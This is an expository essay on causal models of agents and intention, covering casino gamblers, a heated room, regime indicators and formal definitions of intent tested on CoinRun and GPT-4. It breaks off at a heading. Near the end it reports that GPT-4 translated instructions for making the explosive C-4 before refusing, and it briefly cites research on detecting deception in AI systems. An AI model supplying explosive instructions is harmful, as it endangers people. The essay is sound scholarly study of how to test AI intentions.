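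An experimenter can sometimes learn more about the hidden factors than her urge reveals. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) describe a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform and suspects that the company exploits her habits. Every evening she uses either her computer or her phone. She stays within her limit on 65% of evenings if she follows her inclination and on 70% if she ignores it. Using her inclination as a clue when she chooses raises this to 75%. She reaches 80% by noting her inclination, logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, and then deciding which device to use for the evening. The advertisements give her another clue to the hidden factors. These figures come from a constructed model, and the last method works only if she can look at the advertisements without starting her evening's use.

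### An agent that knows its own reasons

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) considers agents in the opposite position. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program is "online" if it learns from its own actions and "offline" if it learns from a record of what others did. Schulte and Poupart argue that an online learner can get the causal effects of its actions from ordinary conditional probabilities.

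This holds if the learner observes every direct cause of its action. If the observations O include all the parents of the action A, then

P(Y | O, A = a) = P(Y | O, do(A = a))

for any outcome Y. Once the values of the parents are known, the equation that the intervention removes contributes only a constant factor, the probability of choosing a given those values, and this factor cancels when we calculate the conditional probability on the left. Put less formally, taking an action tells the agent nothing new about the world if it already knows everything that led to the action.

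Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a player close to the goal in a game such as hockey. The player shoots only if healthy. A shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy with probability 0.5. A player who knows he is healthy calculates a 0.5 probability of scoring whether he treats his shot as an observation or an intervention. If a coach who doesn't know the player's health *sees* him shoot, the coach can infer that he is healthy, so the probability of a goal is 0.5. If the coach *orders* him to shoot, the probability is 0.25.

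The equation requires the agent to have some chance of taking the action in the given situation. This player never shoots when injured, so he has no experience of how such a shot would turn out. More generally, an agent whose observations completely determine its actions has tried only one action in each situation. To learn about the others, it has to vary its behaviour using a source of variation that doesn't introduce a new hidden cause. A random number generator would work, for much the same reason that a coin worked for the experimenter with the barometer.

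Even an agent that meets the condition cannot answer every counterfactual question this way. Schulte and Poupart distinguish "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" from "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" Conditional probabilities answer the first question but not the second, in which the agent already knows the outcome. Raghavan and Bareinboim's limit separates the same two questions, because answering the second requires the scoring mechanism to run twice on the same play.

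Schulte and Poupart support their condition by saying that an agent is "transparent to itself", and so knows the causes of its own actions. This is reasonable for a program whose designers record all its inputs, but it is false of the gambler. He learns from his own experience, as an online learner does, but doesn't know that blinking lights affect him. If he writes down his urge before choosing and then follows a coin or a fixed rule, he does meet the condition, because the urge and the coin or rule are then the only causes of his executed choice, and he knows them. The two results are therefore compatible, and Schulte and Poupart's equation covers the casino once the urge is recorded.

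### The friend in the dream

Ortega's *Measure-Theoretic Causality* explains why an agent should treat its actions differently from its observations. A robot might have a probabilistic model of everything that could happen in its life, including its own actions. If it updates on all these events in the same way, it is like someone watching a film of himself. When it sees itself pick up a stone, it takes this as evidence about the world, as though another robot had done it.

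Ortega compares this with a dream in which the robot talks to a friend, who describes the trouble he had fixing a coffee machine. The robot's own model generates both sides of the conversation, yet the robot does not know in advance what the friend will say. Ortega suggests that the model keeps an *information barrier* between what the robot is supposed to know and what is private to the friend, so the robot's replies cannot depend on the friend's memories. In game theory, the same restriction applies to a player who cannot see an opponent's cards. Mathematically, the restriction gives essentially the same independences as an intervention. Ortega thinks waking life works the same way, with nature in place of the friend.

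The distinction affects what the robot can learn. In Ortega's example, the robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses: the weather controls a barometer, or the barometer controls the weather. Under both, the weather and the reading agree with probability 0.75, so observing dry weather and a "dry" reading doesn't help the robot tell which hypothesis is right. If the robot instead *makes* the weather dry, the probability of a "dry" reading is 0.75 under the first hypothesis but only 0.5 under the second. A "dry" reading then raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The robot would miss this evidence if it treated its own action as an observation.

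According to Ortega, the robot will therefore always regard itself as the originator of its actions, even if its internal state fully determines them. It is right to calculate as though it were the originator only if the barrier holds. In the casino the barrier fails, because drunkenness and blinking lights influence what the gambler does without his knowledge. If he treats his choice as an intervention, he expects to win 30% of the time, like the inspectors' players, but he wins only 15%. From this gap he can infer that something is influencing him, even if he never finds out what. Writing down the urge restores the barrier, because the hidden factors then reach him as an observation.

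### Following or resisting the urge

The split model makes the gambler's inclination an ordinary variable, which improves on striking out his whole choice. But the rule π that maps his inclination to an action still comes from outside the equations, so they don't explain why one gambler follows his urge and another resists it.

Suppose that sober gamblers resist their urges and drunk gamblers give in. Among the people who feel like playing M1, those who end up playing M2 are all sober and win with probability 0.50, while those who stay with M1 are all drunk and win with probability 0.20. For a gambler who feels like playing M1 and doesn't know whether he is drunk, the correct probabilities are 0.45 for M2 and 0.15 for M1. The estimates are wrong because the executed choice, like the original choice, is now evidence about whether the gambler is drunk. The error does not change the advice in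 this casino, but it could in another.

Even if a modeller added a variable for the gambler's inclination to resist and let π take both inclinations into account, something else might influence how he responds to them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee recognise that people may change their minds several times while deliberating, and they count the last choice before acting as the person's natural inclination. This creates a difficulty for a gambler who has learned to do the opposite of what he feels like. If he first feels like playing M1, he decides on M2. If he then treats M2 as his inclination and reverses it, he is back at M1, winning 15% of the time. The rule works only when he applies it once, to the urge that the drink and the lights produced.

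The equations also leave out what the gambler wants. Y records whether he wins, but the researchers pick the rule that makes winning most likely. A gambler trying to lose would have the same urges and face the same machines. The model would represent him by a different π but would not include the reason for the difference.

The casino's owners are agents too, but the model represents them only by the payout table, which they wrote after studying how gamblers choose. If enough customers learned to resist their urges, the owners could swap the table's two columns. Gamblers who resisted would then win 15% of the time, and those who gave in would win 45%. A gambler who tossed a coin would still win 30% of the time, because the owners could not predict from his habits which machine he would play.

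## The heated room: the agent as noise, as a variable, or as a step in time

A gambler's choice of machine changes neither the drink nor the lights that influenced it. But someone who turns on a heater because a room is cold changes the temperature she was responding to. Compagno and Zennaro use a room of this kind as their main example. The weather (W) and a heater (H) both affect the room's temperature (T), so the graph is W → T ← H and T is a collider. Let W be 1 in fine weather and 0 in bad weather, and let H be 1 when the heater is running. Apart from a negligible amount of noise, their equation for the temperature is T = W + H. We can read 0 as cold, 1 as comfortable and 2 as too hot. They then imagine four records from the room:

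| Weather | Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| bad | on | comfortable |
| bad | on | comfortable |
| fine | off | comfortable |
| bad | on | comfortable |

In a Markovian model with this graph, W and H are independent, but in the records the heater runs exactly when the weather is bad. The temperature, which depends on both, never changes, so someone looking only for correlations would conclude that the heater does nothing.

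The natural explanation is an occupant who keeps the room comfortable. Compagno and Zennaro consider placing her in the background terms, among the variables, or in a sequence of time steps.

### The occupant as noise

Without an occupant, the heater's equation is H = U, where the background term U stands for whatever makes it run, such as an erratic timer. A modeller can set the probability of U to match the frequency of bad weather. The weather is bad in three of the four records, so suppose the heater runs with probability 0.75, independently of the weather:

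| Weather | Heater | Temperature | Probability with noise | Probability with the occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | on | comfortable | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| bad | off | cold | 0.1875 | 0 |
| fine | on | too hot | 0.1875 | 0 |
| fine | off | comfortable | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The heater now runs as often as it does in the records, but the room is comfortable only 62.5% of the time. The modeller can raise this to at most 75% by changing the probability of U so that the heater is always on. Four records are too few to rule out luck, since independent noise would produce four comfortable days in a row with probability 0.625⁴, or about 0.15. For forty days, the probability is less than one in a hundred million.

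If the background terms can depend on each other, the modeller can reproduce the records perfectly by making U equal to 1 exactly when the weather is bad. Compagno and Zennaro concede that dependent background terms might fix some of this approach's faults, but they say it would still not let anyone reason about the occupant's intentions.

The model also gives wrong predictions when the room changes. Suppose the landlord installs a stove that burns in bad weather and makes the room comfortable by itself. The temperature is now T = W + H + S, where S = 1 − W is the heat from the stove. In the model with correlated noise, the heater still runs on every bad day, so the room gets too hot. The real occupant would leave the heater off. Adding an arrow from the weather to the heater, with the rule H = 1 − W, gives the same wrong prediction. As with the rifleman who wanted the prisoner dead, the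 rule fits all her past behaviour but leaves out what she cares about.

### The occupant as a variable

To make the heater respond to the temperature, the modeller can add a variable I for the occupant's intention, with an arrow from T to I and another from I to H:

- T = W + H
- I = 1 if T is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- H = I

On a fine day, the heater is off and the room is comfortable. On a bad day, when the occupant needs the heater, the equations have no solution. If the heater is off, the room is cold, so she turns it on. If it is on, the room is comfortable, so she turns it off.

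*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) develops a general theory of models with loops like this one. An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables, but a cyclic model may have none or several. Suppose a thrifty occupant heats the room only when it is already warm enough to use, so that H = 1 if T is at least 0.5. On a bad day, the equations can be satisfied with the heater off in a cold room or on in a comfortable one, and the model doesn't determine how likely each solution is.

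Interventions can create or remove solutions. If somebody forces the original occupant's heater on, the loop disappears and the model gains a solution for bad days, in which the room is comfortable. With the landlord's stove, the model has a solution in all weather, because the stove warms the room and the heater stays off. But if somebody puts the stove out, the model again has no solution for bad days. For this reason, Bongers and colleagues define a model by its equations and the distribution of its background terms, whether or not it has a solution. The modeller can then write down any intervention, but has to check each time whether the resulting model has a solution.

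A heater with adjustable power avoids the contradiction. Suppose the occupant sets it to H = 4(1 − T), so it runs harder when the room is colder. On a bad day, T = H, and the only solution is T = H = 0.8. On a fine day, H = 0 and T = 1. The bad-day temperature stays below 1 because the heater would be off at T = 1.

Real controllers often behave this way. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, examines the governor that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When somebody connects another loom, the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve lets in more steam. Textbooks commonly say that the governor keeps the engine's speed constant, but in their own equations the speed depends slightly on the load. Weinberger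 argues that the governor is better described as matching the supply of steam to the demand. Similarly, the adjustable heater supplies 0.8 units of heat when the weather supplies none.

A modeller can sometimes remove a loop by solving it. For the adjustable heater, this gives H = 0.8(1 − W), which doesn't contain the temperature. Bongers and colleagues show that if the part being removed gives a unique output for every input, the smaller model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the remaining variables. But it leaves out the temperature, which is what the occupant cares about. The modeller therefore needs the full loop to predict what happens if the landlord doubles the heater's effect, so that T = W + 2H. On a bad day, the full loop then gives H = 4/9, while the solved equation still gives 0.8.

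Compagno and Zennaro object that a loop allows backward causation, since an effect of the heater appears among its causes. That doesn't follow for a loop that describes where a system settles. The temperature can affect the heater a minute later, and the heater can affect the temperature a minute after that, without anything affecting its own past. But the on-off heater has no settled state, so its equations cannot describe one.

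### Is an intention a cause?

Compagno and Zennaro attribute the trouble with these models to treating intentions as causal variables, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Donald Davidson took the opposite view in 1963, arguing that the reasons for which people act cause their actions.

Davidson called a desire together with a relevant belief a "primary reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates his argument with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make the trip reasonable, but he went for the haircut. Davidson held that the real reason is the one that caused the action. If he was right, the arrow from I to H is as legitimate as the arrow from H to T.

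Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein argued that a reason is too closely connected with its action to be a cause. David Hume had taught that a cause and its effect are logically independent, but a person does not count as intentionally signalling a turn unless she intends to signal one. Davidson replied that this argument confuses events with their descriptions. Calling a burn a sunburn implies that the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

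Anscombe analysed action using a special sense of the question "Why?" and the agent's knowledge of what she is doing. On the view based on her work, this practical knowledge is part of what makes the movement an intentional action. It is a cause only in Aristotle's sense of a *formal* cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. So "heating the room" describes what the occupant is doing when she presses the switch, and no separate event causes the pressing for I to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, though, that Anscombe did not clearly hold all the views that Davidson attacked.

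Other critics of Davidson distinguish a person's actual reasons from merely possible ones by asking what she would have done in different circumstances. Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it were unhealthy, then she eats it for her health. These critics say such facts depend on her purpose, not on causes. Both sides could therefore write the same equation for when the heater in the room runs, but they would disagree about do(I = 1). For Davidson, it could mean giving the occupant a desire she did not have. If an intention isn't a separate event, that intervention has nothing to set.

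Andersen's *Causal Modeling and the Efficacy of Action* takes a position between the two. Someone who starts making bread dough will probably bake it later. Starting the dough does not cause the baking, because both are stages of making bread, and the person does each in order to make the bread. Andersen holds that such explanations are stronger than causal ones and cannot be reduced to them. Modellers may still treat the connection *as if* it were causal and predict one stage from another, provided that the people involved are acting rationally. A modeller who only wants to predict the heater's behaviour could draw the arrow on these terms without agreeing with Davidson.

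Davidson himself recognised that a desire can cause the right movement in the wrong way. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he lets go without meaning to. Likewise, the occupant's discomfort might make her shiver until her elbow hits the switch. T, I and H would then have the same values as when she turns on the heater deliberately. In one response, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that an agent has to *guide* a movement while it is happening. A deliberate occupant would push harder if the switch were stiff and would stop if she found the heater already on. A sequence of observations and adjustments can represent this guidance, unlike a single arrow from I to H.

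### The occupant as a step in time

In Compagno and Zennaro's third kind of model, an earlier temperature affects the occupant's present intention, which affects the heater's present state. Each arrow runs forward in time, so there is no loop.

The length of the time steps matters. Suppose each step is a day and the occupant runs the heater only if the room was cold the day before. In a spell of bad weather, a cold Monday leads to a heated Tuesday, so the occupant leaves the heater off on Wednesday and the room is cold again. The room is comfortable on only half the bad days.

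The rule works better with two readings a day. Suppose the heater is always off overnight, so the morning temperature is M = W. The occupant turns the heater on if M is below 0.5, and the evening temperature is T = W + H. Every evening is then comfortable, and the heater runs exactly when the weather is bad, as in the records. If the landlord's stove burns overnight, M is 1 and she leaves the heater off, so this model also passes the test that the weather rule failed.

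Pearl has a formula for policy interventions like hers, also called conditional plans. If g(m) is the heater setting that she chooses after a morning temperature of m, then

P(T | do(H = g(M))) = Σₘ P(T | do(H = g(m)), M = m) P(M = m)

The formula splits the days by morning temperature, applies an ordinary intervention within each group, and averages the results. It works because the evening's heating cannot change how cold the morning was.

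Medical statisticians have studied such rules for longer sequences of decisions. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) defines a dynamic treatment regime as a list of decision rules, one for each time interval, that adjust treatment to a patient's changing condition. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (Dawid and Didelez, 2010) describes patients who take an anticoagulant after a stroke. Doctors regularly measure how long the blood takes to clot and adjust the dose when the result is outside a target range. The dose is thus a function of earlier measurements, much as the heater setting is a function of the morning temperature.

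*A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* notes that a treatment with a negligible average effect can still benefit some patients. The heater is such a treatment if bad and fine days are equally common. The room is comfortable half the time whether the heater is always on or always off, but it is comfortable every evening under the occupant's rule.

Physicists also use *feedback interventions*, which Mathias Frisch discusses using the example of beam control at the Large Hadron Collider. Instruments there measure the particle beam's position, and magnets then push the beam back towards its intended path. By Woodward's conditions, such a correction is not an intervention with respect to the beam's later position, because the position that prompted it also affects where the beam goes next. This causes no confusion if the analyst also has the measurement, for the same reason that the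 hockey player who knew he was healthy could calculate the effect of his own shot.

Confusion does arise if the agent uses information that the analyst lacks. Dawid and Didelez describe a statistician who wants to compare treatment strategies using records of a doctor's decisions, some of them based on private information. Similarly, the room's occupant might know when guests are coming and leave the heater off on those days because a crowd will warm the room. An analyst who doesn't know about the guests finds that the evening was comfortable whenever the morning was cold and the heater stayed off, and might then advise the next tenant never to use the heater.

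### The seven requirements

Compagno and Zennaro judge the three approaches by seven requirements. They mark their own method, which compares the system with and without its agent, as meeting all seven.

| Requirement | Noise | Variable | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal grounding: the model without the agent stays available, and different interventions can apply to it | no | no | no |
| State-awareness: the agent responds to a state in the model | no | yes | yes |
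| Goal-directedness: the agent aims at a state in the model | no | yes | yes |
| Explaining data: the model accounts for otherwise unexplained dependencies | no | yes | yes |
| Discriminating intentions: the model helps to separate intended effects from other effects | no | yes | yes |
| Acyclicity: the graph has no loops | yes | no | yes |
| Independence from time: the data need no time dimension | yes | yes | no |

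The marks for goal-directedness seem generous. Suppose the heater breaks and the occupant knows it. If she were pressing the switch to warm the room, she would stop. Under the rule "turn the heater on if the morning is cold", she keeps pressing it every cold morning. The rule includes the state she observes but not the result she wants, and neither the loop nor the time steps add it. The modeller could make the rule depend on whether the heater works, but would have to know her goal first.

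Causal grounding is the only requirement that all three approaches fail, so it is the strongest reason for a new method. Compagno and Zennaro divide it into two parts. We should be able to study a model of the room without the occupant, and to derive models of different occupants from that model.

### A label for who runs the heater

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds a *regime indicator* to the graph, which can distinguish a heater that runs by itself from one that somebody controls. For a medical treatment, the indicator is a node F with three values: somebody gives the treatment, somebody withholds it, or the regime is *idle*, meaning the choice is left to "some uncontrolled external source". F has no probability distribution because it labels the circumstances in which the other variables take their values. Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering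 such variables in 1993, but says Pearl soon largely abandoned them "for reasons obscure to this author".

In the room example, F's only arrow goes into H. An idle regime can include agents, since the uncontrolled source in a medical study is often a doctor. But Dawid and Didelez allow regimes to stand for any different contexts, so one value of F can be "timer", where the heater runs at random, and another "occupant", where it follows the occupant's rule.

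That rule depends on the morning temperature, which the timer does not use. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) allows a variable to have different parents in different regimes, and the common graph shows every arrow that is active in at least one regime. But Compagno and Zennaro call a policy intervention well behaved only if it keeps or reduces the inputs of the equation it replaces, which would exclude the occupant's rule.

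For each regime, we can factorise the probabilities of the morning temperature, the heater and the evening temperature:

P(M, H, T) = P(M) × P(H | M) × P(T | M, H)

Only the middle factor depends on who controls the heater. Dawid and Didelez use the term *stability* for the assumption that the other factors stay the same. A modeller who accepts it can set F to "timer" and study the room without the occupant, or replace the middle factor to represent the occupant, a forgetful tenant, or somebody who likes the cold. This meets both parts of the causal grounding requirement. Compagno and Zennaro's criticism applies to a model with one occupant's policy fixed in its equations, but the approach does not require the policy to be fixed.

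The indicator doesn't remove the loop. In a graph with a single temperature variable, an arrow from T to H creates a cycle under the "occupant" regime. The modeller still needs the morning temperature, or something else that the heater does not affect.

It also does not supply missing data. The occupant's records contain no cold morning with the heater off and no warm morning with it on, so nobody can tell from them what the room would be like without her, even if stability holds. That requires either observing the room under another regime or already knowing how it heats up.

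Dawid's approach can also represent what the occupant wants to do when she can't do it. He separates the treatment someone selects for a patient from the treatment the patient receives, much as the split model of the casino separated a gambler's urge from his play. Let H\* be the setting the occupant chooses each morning, and suppose an investigator has locked the heater off. The evening is then cold on days when she chooses "on" and comfortable on all others. Because her choice depends on the weather, it still predicts the temperature even though it no longer affects the heater.

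Dawid calls a treatment assignment *ignorable* if the selection carries no further information about the outcome once we know which treatment the investigator imposes. The occupant's choices are not ignorable. No one could learn this from her ordinary records, because in them the heater always has the setting she chooses. Dawid therefore thinks that an assumption of ignorability must rest on other knowledge, such as knowing that a randomising device made the selection.

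### Whether the model needs a clock

The time-based model with a regime indicator fails only the requirement that the data have no time dimension. Compagno and Zennaro formalize this requirement as independent records drawn from the same distribution. The requirement has practical advantages, since surveys and medical files often contain a single entry per person, and nobody can go back to take an earlier reading.

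The model with a morning and an evening can produce such data. If each day's weather is independent of the last, so are the daily records of W, H and T, and the modeller can treat M as an unrecorded variable. The graph is then W → M → H → T, plus W → T. It has no loop, and none of its variables needs a date. The loop arose here because one variable stood for the temperature both before and after the occupant acted. Compagno and Zennaro prove that a dynamic treatment with two time steps is a special case of their operator if the rule is the only link between the steps.

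A causal model can also leave out time if the system has settled. Weinberger uses the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to explain a method that the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1953. If the gas is in a sealed container in a heat bath, the container fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, and these determine the pressure. If a movable piston fixes the pressure instead, temperature and pressure determine the volume. The causal order is the order in which we have to solve the equations, and it does not depend on when anything happens.

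The same method works for a room with a good thermostat. If G is the temperature set on the dial, then T = G once the room has settled, so the equation T = W + H gives H = G − W. The weather and the dial determine the heater's output, as the load determines the steam supply in Weinberger's account of the governor. This model has no loop and no time steps, and G represents the goal. The model would be wrong for the first hour after a change in the weather, while the heater is still adjusting, and on days so cold that the heater cannot bring the room to G.

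A modeller can therefore choose whether to leave time out of a thermostat model. The device acts in time, and a modeller with frequent readings gains nothing by ignoring their order. A modeller with only daily records can use the settled model or include the morning temperature as an unrecorded variable.

People can also act before there is anything to correct. Weinberger mentions Peter Sterling's concept of *allostasis*, which emphasises how organisms anticipate their needs instead of waiting for a quantity to drift. Suppose the occupant reads a forecast of bad weather in the evening and sets the heater to start before dawn. The room never gets cold, so the heater cannot be responding to an earlier cold temperature. A modeller can put the forecast in the graph in place of M, and the arrows still run forward in time. But the forecast matters to the occupant only because the room would be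 cold in the morning if she did nothing. Measuring the temperature more often would not detect that cold, because her action prevents it.

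## The gardener and the mouse: models with decisions and goals built in

A record of temperatures cannot show why the occupant sets her heater before dawn, but two groups of computer scientists have built models that can represent such reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses separate kinds of variable for an agent's choices and goals, and defines what the agent intends in terms of them. In its simplest example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She would not want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts with a system whose choices and goals are unlabelled, and uses experiments to look for them. Its example is a mouse on an icy floor.

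### An equation left blank

A causal influence model is a structural causal model with three kinds of endogenous variable. Chance variables have ordinary equations. Utility variables also have equations, and their numerical values measure how well things turn out for the agent. Decision variables have no equation. The arrows into a decision show only what the agent knows when she makes it, and a *policy* is a rule that turns this information into a choice. Once a policy supplies the missing equation, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and we can calculate the agent's expected utility. Her task is to pick the policy with the highest expected utility.

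Suppose that it rains on 30% of days and that Alice's plants grow on any day when they get water. A day's growth is worth 10 to her, and watering costs her 3 in time and effort. She has to water in the morning, before she knows whether it will rain. With R for rain, D for watering, G for growth and U for utility, the equations are:

- G = D or R
- U = 10G − 3D

She waters, because her utility is then 10 − 3 = 7, with the plants certain to grow, compared with an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she doesn't.

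Alice waters the plants to make them grow, yet the graph has no arrow from G to D. Compagno and Zennaro object that decision and utility variables, like the intention variable in the heated room, create a loop. But the models that Ward and colleagues use have no loops, because their graphs are acyclic by definition. The plants' growth affects what Alice does only because somebody compares 7 with 3, outside the graph, and fills the gap with the better policy.

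Leaving the equation blank helps when the system changes. Under the rule "turn the heater on if the morning is cold", the occupant kept pressing the switch after the heater had broken. If the model instead includes how much she values a comfortable evening, we can work out a new policy for the broken heater. Pressing the switch takes a little effort and now brings no warmth, so she stops.

### Would she have done it anyway?

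As a first approximation, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the chosen one, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. If growth were guaranteed, not watering would be worth 10, which is more than the 7 that watering is worth, so Alice intended the growth. Suppose that watering also turns the garden path to mud, which she foresees and doesn't mind. If the mud were guaranteed, not watering would still be worth only 3, so she did not intend the mud.

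Hal Ashton calls this direct intent in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). The law also recognises a weaker kind, oblique intent, which covers effects that someone foresaw but did not want, such as the deaths of the passengers when somebody blows up a plane for the insurance money. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds a definition of oblique intent to two accounts that compare what an agent did with what she would otherwise have done.

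The approximation does not specify which other action to consider. The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which describes a man choosing between two jobs. Either would pay him $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and require effort, which subtracts 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. He takes the first. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Both answers are reasonable, so the modeller has to choose a *reference set* of alternatives.

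An agent can also have more than one sufficient reason for an action. In another example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants to kill both. If either death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person, so neither death passes the test alone. The remedy is to test both deaths together. Each counts as intended if guaranteeing both would change Louis's mind and guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes would not. This *minimality* condition also excludes irrelevant effects. Guaranteeing growth and mud together would stop Alice from watering, but guaranteeing growth alone would be enough, so the mud remains unintended.

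Finally, watering makes no difference on a rainy day. Ward and colleagues therefore use a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some settings of the background variables and leaves its equation alone in the rest. In their full definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables that includes the outcome, and for each variable a set of settings in which to fix it. The given setting is among those for the outcome.
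2. Some policy π′ in the reference set would do at least as well as π if each of these variables took, in its chosen settings, the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings would be enough.

If U′ stands for utility after the contextual interventions, the second condition is E(U | π) ≤ E(U′ | π′). For Alice, π is watering, which is worth 7, and π′ is not watering:

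| When growth is guaranteed | Value of not watering |
|---|---|
| Never | 3 |
| On rainy days | 3 |
| On dry days | 10 |
| Every day | 10 |

The smallest sufficient guarantee covers the dry days. Alice therefore intentionally makes her plants grow on dry days but not on rainy ones, although she waters on both. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of that outcome in her own model of the world. On rainy days, Alice's decision to water is not an actual cause of the growth, because the plants would have grown without her.

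However, minimality can exclude too much. Suppose that 60% of days are hot and dry, 10% are cool and dry, and 30% are rainy. Guaranteeing growth on the hot dry days alone raises the value of not watering to 6 + 3 = 9, which already exceeds 7. The cool dry days are therefore superfluous, and the definition implies that Alice does not intentionally make her plants grow on them. Yet she does the same thing on those days for the same reason, and it works. If the modeller instead divides the hot dry days into six equally common kinds, any four of the seven kinds of dry day are enough. The cool kind can be one of the four, so Alice now intentionally makes the plants grow on cool dry days too. It seems implausible that her intentions depend on how finely the modeller classifies the weather.

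### Aiming at an outcome and causing it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over causal models and assume that she maximises expected utility. She intends to *affect* a variable if it belongs to a minimal set of the kind that explained Louis's bomb. She intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if it is the one she likes best among those she considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. Because he prefers survival, he does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

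Ward and colleagues object to the second stage. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns more the longer its user watches. The best result for the program is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the program can't cause this. Under the older definition, it intends the viewing while the user sleeps, but not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce. The objection seems sound, but the older definition handles Alice's case better in one respect. She is aiming at growth when she picks up the watering can, whatever the weather does later. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe intending to bring something about as prospective, whereas the newer definition concerns what an agent intentionally caused in a particular setting. On a rainy day, Alice can aim at growth without causing it.

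They also discuss Davidson's climber, who lets go of the rope because the thought of doing so unnerves him. They argue that an action is intended only if the agent had at least two options, and that the climber had no alternative at that moment. This correctly implies that he didn't intend to let go, but only because the modeller already knows that he had lost control.

The choice of variables can also change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop before reaching five others. In a model with separate variables for the collision and the death, he intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the simpler model suits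 somebody who cannot imagine the collision without the death. Halpern and Friedenberg returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), at a conference on artificial intelligence and law. Compagno and Zennaro cite it when they consider agents who do not know exactly how a system works.

### Testing programs for intentions

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes her policy. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent who chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when she strictly gains by it. The definitions can disagree for other agents. A nervous gardener who stops watering whenever anybody changes anything would, by the behavioural definition, intend the mud as well as the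 growth. Ward and colleagues concede that this definition applies to "a very broad range of systems", but say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

The tests it reported in 2024 were modest. Some reinterpreted earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they placed the coin in front of the character instead, the program still ran to the end. By the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was, so by the same definition it did intend to get it. In principle, the analysis should also have checked sets that combine getting the coin with other outcomes, but this was not feasible.

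The other tests were a few conversations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana at the start, GPT-4 stopped hinting, but if the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

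In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

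In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. It did not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on what the user knew with respect to GPT-4's answer, because it also affected the answer by another route. A sprinkler in the garden can cause the same problem, because it both helps the plants grow and dampens the soil. If Alice stops watering after somebody installs one, she may have wanted her plants to grow, or she may have wanted damp soil for the worms.

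This problem is especially hard to avoid with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that their beliefs shift easily with context, and that they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who edits the prompt may therefore not know whether the model has changed its beliefs or started playing a different role. A successful test also doesn't show where a goal came from. In the banana game, the researchers had typed it in, but according to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), an experiment can identify the mechanism behind a behaviour without showing whether training, the prompt or the surrounding software supplied the objective.

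### The mouse on the ice

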